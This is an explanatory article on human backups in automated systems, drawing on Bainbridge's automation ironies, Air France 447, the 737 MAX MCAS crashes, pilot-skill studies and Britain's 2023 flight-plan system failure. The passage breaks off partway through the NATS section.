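# Human fail-safes in automated systems: who takes over when automation fails

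## What a human fail-safe is and why automated systems still have one

A human fail-safe is a person whose job is to catch an automated system's failure or to take over from it. Airliners, driverless taxis, hospital software and AI programs that write code all rely on such people, even where the makers describe the product as automatic. Engineers usually use "fail-safe" to mean a part that drops into a harmless state when something breaks, like a train brake that clamps on when air pressure is lost. A human fail-safe can't guarantee that result, because the person has to notice the problem and act, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after months in which nothing went wrong.

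A takeover is the moment when control or a decision passes from the machine to a person. One happened in June 2024, while Boeing's Starliner capsule was carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) describes the capsule as "usually autonomous". On the approach, five of its small steering thrusters failed. According to NASA's *Boeing's Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*, the crew flew by hand at a holding point 200 metres from the station while teams on the ground test-fired the thrusters and recovered four of them. At 10 metres, the mission team paused again to check that the capsule was ready before it docked automatically.

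The astronauts could not have finished the trip by piloting skill alone. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that investigators later found Starliner had lost the ability to move forward and could not dock until some thrusters recovered. Nobody was hurt, but in February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap.

### Four roles, and what happens if the person does nothing

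The human fail-safe on Starliner was many people with different jobs, as it is in most automated systems. A monitor watches a running system continuously and steps in unasked, as a safety driver does in a test car. An operator on call waits for the system to send a request, like the remote worker who tells a robotaxi whether it may pass a blocked lane. A reviewer approves or rejects outputs before they take effect. A rescuer restores service once the system has stopped, for instance by fetching a stranded car. On Starliner, the teams who spotted three helium leaks before the crew slept were monitoring, the check at 10 metres was a review, and the work on the thrusters was a rescue.

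Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish handover from error detection. In handover, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. This requires someone who already understands the situation. In error detection, a person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. That is possible only if the person can see the error, and a system often looks exactly the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

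It also matters what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement on this basis. Involvement is constitutive when the system cannot produce its output without the person, and corrective when the system produces its output anyway but the person can prevent, change or override it. An older, widely used scale of automation has these two kinds at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. An operator who falls asleep therefore halts a level 5 system but not a level 6 one.

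A reviewer is normally a gate, and a monitor is normally a switch. An operator on call is a gate for the one question the vehicle is waiting on. The rescuer fits neither label well, because by then nothing is running that anyone could approve or override. One person can also be both a gate and a switch. The driver of a partly automated car is a gate when setting the destination, since the car goes nowhere without one, and a switch when supervising the steering, which would continue anyway. A gate is not necessarily safer, because, as Baum and Laux point out, someone who clicks "approve" on everything oversees nothing, even though the process requires their approval.

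### Failures from inside and outside

An intrinsic failure comes from the automated system's own limits, such as a misread object or a wrong answer. Many occur in edge cases, rare situations that the designers did not foresee or test. An external failure starts outside the decision-making system, with a blocked sensor, a power cut or a lost network. Better software should reduce intrinsic failures, but a better vision model cannot prevent a power cut.

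Real incidents often can't be sorted this way. Starliner's thruster problems involved both hardware and software. SpaceQ (2026) lists the investigators' most probable causes, which include propellant turning to vapour in the lines and valve parts deforming and restricting the flow. Firing commands from the capsule's guidance system had added to the strain on the thrusters, and its fault-detection software then switched them off.

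The parties involved in a failure sometimes disagree about where it began. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down for four or five seconds near Tampa before the autopilot corrected it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French air accident bureau (BEA), cites preliminary American data indicating that this probably happened during a switchover between flight-control computers. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data in those computers. Passengers who are suing the companies reject that explanation and blame the switchover, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be true, since a computer that handles corrupted data badly is itself flawed.

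### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic paper on why people are kept in automated systems even when the machine does the job better. It discusses chemical plants and flight decks, and gives several reasons. Automating a rare mode of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with nobody in them. The main reason is that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can work out how to automate, and leave the operator the rest. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody has planned much support for them.

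Two duties make up most of this remainder. One is to monitor the automatic system, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable, and has no obvious standard for doing so.

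The other duty is to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent a year watching screens may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Automation therefore leaves operators less skilled, even though a takeover requires more skill than average, because the process is usually already misbehaving and needs unusual actions.

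Wilmore and Williams were in a far better position because they had flown Starliner by hand for about two hours on launch day, the day before they had to take over. Few human fail-safes get such recent practice. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training, which is awkward for anyone hoping to save on staff. She suggests that operators take manual control for part of every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible, but acknowledges that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

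Much of this was reasoning from a modest number of studies and from knowledge of particular plants. Later research has supported the core argument but shifted its emphasis. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, review work in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight demands. Researchers have since measured a drop in unaided performance among doctors too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to software agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", though the evidence for agents is still at an early stage.

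The out-of-the-loop problem and automation bias are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a task they no longer perform. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft needs time and information, and one whose skills have faded needs practice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which leads people to overlook problems the machine failed to flag or to follow its wrong advice. More time, information or practice does little for a skilled, alert radiologist who trusts the software too much. The research that Gan and Gan review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

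### Who must respond: the driving levels

Car makers and regulators have had to write down how the driver and the system divide the work. The usual scale comes from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from level 0, where the system gives no more than warnings and momentary help, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself under all conditions. The three levels that matter most for human fail-safes differ in who must respond when the system fails.

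At level 2, the driver must take over immediately when the automation fails, without being told to. The car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still driving and, as the monitor, must catch whatever the system misses.

At level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, and the person becomes what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, this user must respond in good time to a request to intervene, react to relevant failures elsewhere in the vehicle, and decide whether and how to stop the car. The user does not have to watch for pedestrians that a working system might miss. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that the request exists because a system that can drive in normal conditions may be unable to cope with its own breakdown. The driver is therefore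 an operator on call, and all of Bainbridge's worries about taking over without having been actively in control apply.

At level 4 the system itself must respond. The person inside does not take part in the driving and may be asleep in the back seat. There may still be on-call operators and rescuers, but they work from an office or a service van.

A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Its form depends on the place and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt where it is. The word "minimal" overstates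 the current definition. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but every later version refers only to reducing the risk. A stopped car can still block an ambulance, for example. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state, which is one reason pilots remain aboard.

### A worse backup can still mean fewer accidents

Bainbridge's argument concerns the quality of the backup, and it does not follow that automation makes the whole arrangement more dangerous. A simple multiplication shows why. If harm results whenever the system fails and the person misses the failure, then

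harm rate = failure rate × human miss rate.

In a hypothetical example, an early system fails once in 100 tasks, and its human fail-safe misses 10% of the failures. An improved version fails once in 10,000 tasks, but the person, now bored and out of practice, misses half of the failures.

| Per million tasks | Early system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 100 |
| Caught by the person | 9,000 | 50 |
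| Uncaught | 1,000 | 50 |

Uncaught failures fall twentyfold, from 1,000 to 50 per million, even though the person has become five times as likely to miss one. If the person caught nothing, there would be 100 per million, still a tenth of the early figure. Uncaught failures would increase only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the failure rate shrank, and a miss rate that starts at 10% can grow at most tenfold.

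The middle row of the table shows that the person used to prevent 9,000 harms and now prevents 50, so an employer has much less reason to pay for keeping that person's skills up. Gan and Gan model this choice for an organisation in which people and an automatic checker look for errors together. In their numerical illustration, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors with the least informative checker and 99.3% with the most informative one. But with the most informative checker, the organisation stops routine practice, and when the checker first breaks down, staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the least informative one. No one in the model is complacent; the managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs more than it saves on an ordinary day. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but it does not recover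 the errors missed in the first.

The multiplication also assumes that failures arrive one at a time. If a hundred failures are spread over a year, an operator may be free to handle each one. If all hundred happen within ten minutes, ten operators who need five minutes for each can handle only twenty in that time, and the other eighty must wait. Robotaxis had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout. A shared cause can also disable the machine and the person together, as when one blocked sensor feeds false readings to both the autopilot and the pilot's instruments. In such cases, the miss rate measured on ordinary days does not apply.

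The formula also omits delay, so a failure counts as caught no matter how late the catch comes. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if a process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

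## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the backup for failed sensors

Three airliners crashed between 2009 and 2019 after external sensors gave false readings, and 574 people died. The pilots were the backup in each case. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, the automation disconnected when its speed readings became inconsistent, and two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night. On two Boeing 737 MAX jets, software kept pushing the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software did not hand control to the pilots, who had to recognise what it was doing and find the way to switch it off.

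### Air France 447, minute by minute

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Almost two years after the crash, search teams found the wreckage 3,900 metres down and raised both flight recorders. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight in detail from the recorders' data, with times in UTC.

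An airliner works out its speed from Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle value. If one reading strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both. This arrangement works well when one probe fails but poorly when weather affects all three. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a heated probe faster than the heater can melt them. The crystals bounce off the outside, so no visible ice builds up. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

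At about 2:00 the captain went to rest. He left the controls with the 32-year-old copilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flying hours and was also acting as his deputy. The copilot in the left-hand seat, who was monitoring, had more than twice as many hours. The two copilots expected some turbulence. At around 2:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed down a little.

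The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the automatic thrust followed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60 as the flight controls changed from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, below the point where the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law has no such limit, only a warning. The pilots therefore lost their autopilot, reliable speed readings and stall protection almost at once, while cruising within about 1.5 degrees of the angle that sets off the warning.

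A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying corrected by moving the stick sideways, nearly from stop to stop, and also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and made the aircraft climb. The other pilot noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings, read out fault messages in a disorganised way, and then asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again, after 29 seconds of false values. At 2:10:49 the roll was under control and the aircraft had not stalled, with an angle of attack slightly below 5 degrees.

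Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full power and pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. Meanwhile the movable tailplane had begun shifting to a steep nose-up setting, where it stayed for the rest of the flight. At 2:11:37 the left-hand pilot took control, but the other pilot took it back almost immediately without announcing it. When the captain returned a few seconds later, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. None of the three pilots diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

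The BEA simulated the first part of this sequence without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. A pilot who levelled the wings and did nothing else would therefore have had time to think. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed also gives pilots time. They switch off the automatic systems, set a known nose angle and engine thrust from memory, and then look up more exact values. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but the copilots did not connect the missing speeds with the procedure.

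### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning on Air France 447 was far less helpful than it seems, as its timing shows. This may help explain how professional pilots could ignore a voice calling "stall" for 54 seconds.

| Time after autopilot disconnection | State of the aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 seconds | Nose rising after the first pull | Two bursts, each under a second |
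| 46 seconds | Climbing through about 37,500 feet | Starts sounding continuously |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | Falling fast, angle of attack above 40 degrees | Stops |
| Just over 2 minutes | Pilot lowers the nose, angle of attack decreases | Starts again |

The first two bursts of the stall warning should have been longer. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound. With all three probes iced, the computers calculated a very low Mach number and raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees. The real angle of attack was well below that, so the warning stopped.

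The stall warning later went silent for a different reason. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. Airbus's engineers had a sensible reason for this rule, since the sensors need enough airflow to work and would otherwise cause false alarms. But in the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below the limit. When the pilot finally, and correctly, pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. This could easily have suggested to a confused crew that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

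Other indications were misleading too. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. At 2:10:26 it came back set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The procedure called for the crew to switch it off, but they never did. Around the time of the continuous warning, the speed-prediction arrow on the right-hand display probably indicated strong acceleration, because a thawing probe had just made the measured speed jump. Pilots learn to regard flying too fast as a serious danger, although it is much less dangerous on modern airliners than they tend to think. A pilot who believed the aircraft was flying too fast would have had a reason to pull up, but the recorders cannot show whether this pilot believed it. The cockpit also had no direct display of the angle of attack, the one measurement that would have shown the crew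 whether the aircraft was stalling.

The BEA also drew on laboratory research into why people miss alarms. People under a heavy workload may not notice a sound, particularly when it conflicts with what they see, and flying on instruments is mostly visual.

### Thirteen crews who kept control

Probes had also frozen on other long-haul Airbus flights, and the BEA studied 13 such events from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and nine crews got a stall warning. All 13 crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits and later regained autopilot and automatic thrust. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

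The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the memory items or the rest of the procedure, and four did not even identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. They stayed safe through ordinary flying, by holding a cruising attitude or descending to gain some margin. The designers' plan for this failure had therefore not worked as written on any of the flights. The good outcomes made that easy to overlook, and they do not show that the backup worked or that the Air France crew were unusually poor.

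Some of the successes were also less secure than they look. Two crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. The autopilot could then have moved the controls in ways unsuited to the real speed. On a TAM flight in 2003, both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. Unlike the Air France 447 crew, they pushed down hard when the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. This flight was not included in the group of 13 because no crew report was available.

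Thirteen successes are also too few to show that a backup is reliable. If one crew in five would lose the aircraft in such an event, all 13 crews would still land safely about 5% of the time. The BEA chose these events because it had data on them, so they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

In a wider set of 17 crew accounts, many pilots said that the stall warning had surprised them and seemed inconsistent with the situation, so it is difficult to treat the disbelief on Air France 447 as one crew's failing. According to the BEA's human-factors group, designers can count on pilots to respond correctly only under certain conditions. The signs of trouble must be believable, quick to identify and strong enough to interrupt whatever the crew is doing. Pilots must have practised the immediate actions until they are reflexes. Nothing else in the cockpit should point towards a different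 action.

### MCAS and the assumed four seconds

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. To offset this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that angled the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It therefore could not detect a disagreement between the sensors, as the A330's computers could with their speed readings.

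Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with one sensor reading roughly 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up with the trim switch on the control wheel, but about five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. This crew did cut the power to the tailplane motor, as the emergency procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

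Boeing had considered that MCAS might malfunction. According to the magazine Flying, the company assumed that pilots would easily recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar emergency in which the tailplane motor keeps running, so it gave them no specific training on MCAS. In an internal design document, Boeing wrote that a typical pilot would react in about four seconds, and that taking more than ten would be catastrophic.

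These few seconds mattered because of how regulators certify aircraft. The manufacturer rates how bad each failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A failure with "major" effects may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. One with "catastrophic" effects must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in ordinary flight as major because it assumed the pilot would quickly counter it. The safety case therefore depended on the pilot's reaction time. If Boeing had assumed that pilots needed 15 seconds, a design that relied on one sensor could not have passed.

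In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined whether Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots under realistic conditions, as a manufacturer would normally have to test a valve. The false sensor reading activated MCAS and also made one pilot's control column shake, which is the 737's stall warning. Because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct speed and altitude readings, it also triggered messages that the two pilots' displays of both disagreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" on the Ethiopian flight. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tailplane movement that MCAS would cause but not the underlying sensor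 failure or its alarms, so the test pilots had only one strange symptom to explain, without the others that the accident pilots had to sort through to work out which mattered.

The alarms also pointed the pilots away from the right procedure. Runaway trim normally moves the tailplane continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot used the trim switch. A shaking column suggests that the aircraft is about to stall, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Disagreeing speeds have their own checklist. According to the NTSB, as quoted in the magazine Aerospace America, this combination "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the procedure that would have overridden MCAS. The extra alarms gave the crew more work before they could start on the right task, so reaction times measured with a single fault did not apply.

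Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* reports Boeing's defence that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The procedure existed, and using it early enough would probably have saved both flights. But this shows only that a rescue was possible, and a safety case must also establish how often and how quickly ordinary crews would manage it. Boeing was not solely at fault. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) notes that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts. The NTSB made seven recommendations and stressed that it was examining the assumptions and leaving the pilots' actions to the accident investigations.

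### What happens to pilots' skills

After both disasters, many people asked whether automation had left pilots unable to fly. Experiments show that the answer depends on the skill, although Bainbridge's worry about fading skills would predict that pilots had lost the ability.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. Each flew routine phases of flight with different amounts of automation. The researchers told a second pilot in the cockpit to do routine tasks on request but never to point out a problem.

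Basic handling held up fairly well, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Flying by raw instruments alone during the arrival phase, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, against 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot avoided making a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have broken off the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Most still knew how to operate the old radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

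In one simulator test that closely resembled Air France 447, researchers secretly disabled the messages that would normally have announced the failure, then blocked the air-pressure system so that every speed display was wrong. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Half needed no more than two warnings to resolve the problem, while the rest had between 4 and 13. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the others, perhaps because their training covers only a few familiar faults.

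The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20% of the time on autopilot but only 7% in fully manual flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that people who habitually stop following the automation lose practice in reasoning about the aircraft. But the study had 16 pilots and no measurements from earlier in their careers, so the less attentive pilots may always have been worse at diagnosing faults.

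*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, found more decay in manual flying skills. In the study, 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew a landing approach by hand, without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely, and fleet type predicted precision better than rank did. Recent practice mattered more than total flying experience or time since flight school. The pilots had not been assigned to fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

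The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots drifted from the ideal path, which reveals smaller losses of skill. Their pilots were out of practice but could still fly by hand. Air France 447 fits this finding only partly. The copilot's violent stick movements were a handling problem, and the BEA recommended changes to manual-flying training. But by the time of the continuous stall warning he had the roll under control, and the crew did not correctly understand what the aircraft was doing. An extra hour of hand-flying in smooth air each month would not have taught them to understand it.

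### Rescues that leave no accident file

All this evidence comes from crashes, dangerous incidents or failures that researchers set up on purpose, so it is a poor basis for judging how good pilots are as a backup. An accident file exists only because the last defence failed. If a crew notices a faulty reading, uses the correct instrument instead and lands on time, the only record may be a line in the maintenance log.

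*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, cites observations of normal operations in which pilots managed an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights. In a million flights, that makes 200,000 on which a crew dealt with a fault, compared with a handful of accidents at most. The paper contrasts this figure with the estimate that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, which people often cite as a reason to give pilots less to do. That estimate is based on investigations of crashes, so it doesn't measure how many crashes pilots prevent.

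The 20% figure also needs care, because many of those malfunctions are minor and a large share of the flights would have arrived safely if nobody had intervened. Nobody has counted how many would not have, so the figure can't be used to work out how many lives pilots save. It does show that dealing with faults is a routine part of the job. An airline that removed its pilots would also need automation that could handle those 200,000 flights, including the faults that crews now fix so easily that designers never hear of them.

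On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew, who had an extra pilot travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, eventually cut power to the tailplane motor and flew on to Jakarta by trimming manually. They needed several minutes and the third pilot's help, rather than four seconds, which weakens any claim by Boeing that the flight proves pilots can cope. Their log entry mentioned disagreements between the speed and altitude displays but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, so the best available warning about MCAS did not reach the people who needed it. Engineers worked on the faults described and released the aircraft for its next flight.

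Cases of unreliable airspeed are hard to study, even for a determined investigator. The BEA knew of further cases on Airbuses but had too little information to analyse them. In the 13 it did examine, the recorders had not always captured the stall warning or all three speed and angle-of-attack readings. The airlines had kept flying, so nobody had needed to reconstruct the events in full.

### Redesign, retraining and the courts

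After Air France 447 crashed, killing all 228 people on board, the BEA issued 41 recommendations on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design. European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of probe that had iced up. Regulators in Europe and the United States later required airline pilots to train in recognising and recovering from stalls and other loss of control. Earlier training had mostly dealt with the approach to a stall.

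The MAX needed a more fundamental change. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA did not let it fly passengers again until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also practise an MCAS malfunction in a simulator before flying the aircraft. The training helps, but the redesign helps more because MCAS no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly if a pilot reacts slowly or misreads the alarms.

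French courts have since had to decide how much responsibility Airbus and Air France bore for the Flight 447 crash, given that the pilots had a chance to prevent it. In April 2023 a court acquitted both companies. It accepted that they had made some errors but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court overturned the acquittal, convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The BEA's list of causes had included the crew's inappropriate control inputs and failure to diagnose the stall, though its job was to improve safety, not to assign blame. Al Jazeera's *French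 court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that Airbus planned to appeal.

In the United States, the criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the regulator, and it never went before a jury. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out the history. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution, but told the court in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. In May 2025 they reached a new deal under which the department would drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal required an additional $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and spending on safety and quality, and allowed Boeing to choose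 its own compliance consultant.

The trial judge dismissed the case in November 2025, saying he had no authority to refuse even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Victims' families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the dismissal. The court refused on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the matter (Curley, 2026). The appeals judges' summary of the facts attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. This is accurate but incomplete. It omits MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and the Ethiopian crew knew enough to use the right switches.

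The families have had more success in civil court. Naoise Connolly Ryan, named in the Fifth Circuit case, lost her husband Mick, a United Nations worker, on the Ethiopian flight. In August 2026 she heard Boeing accept 100% of the responsibility for that crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A Chicago jury awarded the family $29 million (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*).

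## Britain's air traffic control failure of August 2023: one flight plan and a return to manual work

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan stopped the computer system that processes flight plans for most of British airspace, and then its backup. Staff went back to entering plans by hand. They knew how to do the work and had hours to respond, while the pilots of Air France 447 had minutes. But the staff could enter fewer than a tenth as many plans as the system normally handled, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

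### One code for two places

Airlines file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace, giving the aircraft type, speed and route. In Europe, plans go first to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. It adds detail to the route and forwards the plan to the countries along the way. In Britain, the plan goes to NATS, the company that runs air traffic control between airports. A NATS system called FPRSA-R picks out the British part of the route and converts it for the computers that supply controllers with flight data.

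At 8:32 that morning, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, later appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan complied with international rules.

The plan contained two versions of the route. The airline's version could name an airway, a fixed route in the sky, without listing every waypoint, or named position, along it. Eurocontrol's version added the missing waypoints. Some waypoints share a code. DVL stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, about 4,000 nautical miles apart, and this flight would pass both. The table simplifies the route that NATS published in its final investigation report.

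| Waypoint, in flying order | In the airline's version | In Eurocontrol's version |
|---|---|---|
| DVL (Devil's Lake) | Yes | Yes |
| APSOV (entry to British airspace) | Yes | Yes |
| SITET (exit from British airspace) | No | Yes |
| ETRAT | No | Yes |
| DVL (Deauville) | No | Yes |
| LGL | Yes | Yes |

The software found the entry point, APSOV, and the exit point, SITET, in Eurocontrol's version. It then looked for both in the airline's version so that it could extract the section between them. It found APSOV but not SITET. The rules allow the airline's version to omit the exit point, so the software tried the next waypoint, ETRAT, which was also missing, and then DVL, the code for Deauville. It matched Devil's Lake, which has the same code and which the aircraft would pass about six hours before reaching Britain. The result showed the flight leaving British airspace before entering it.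 If Deauville had had a different code, the search would have moved on to LGL and succeeded.

NATS listed six conditions that all had to hold for the failure to happen and called the combination extremely rare. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans in five years without encountering it. But at 3 million plans a year, a one-in-15-million combination would occur once every five years on average. NATS had also given the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, a design document that covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and neither company found the omission in testing.

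### Why the backup failed too

The contradiction triggered a critical exception, an error from which the software had no planned way to continue. The main system recorded the error and disconnected itself from the controllers' computers. The backup took over, received the same plan, recorded the same error and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which would have helped if a server had broken or lost power. But it ran the same software as the main system. The chance of losing both is

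P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main has failed).

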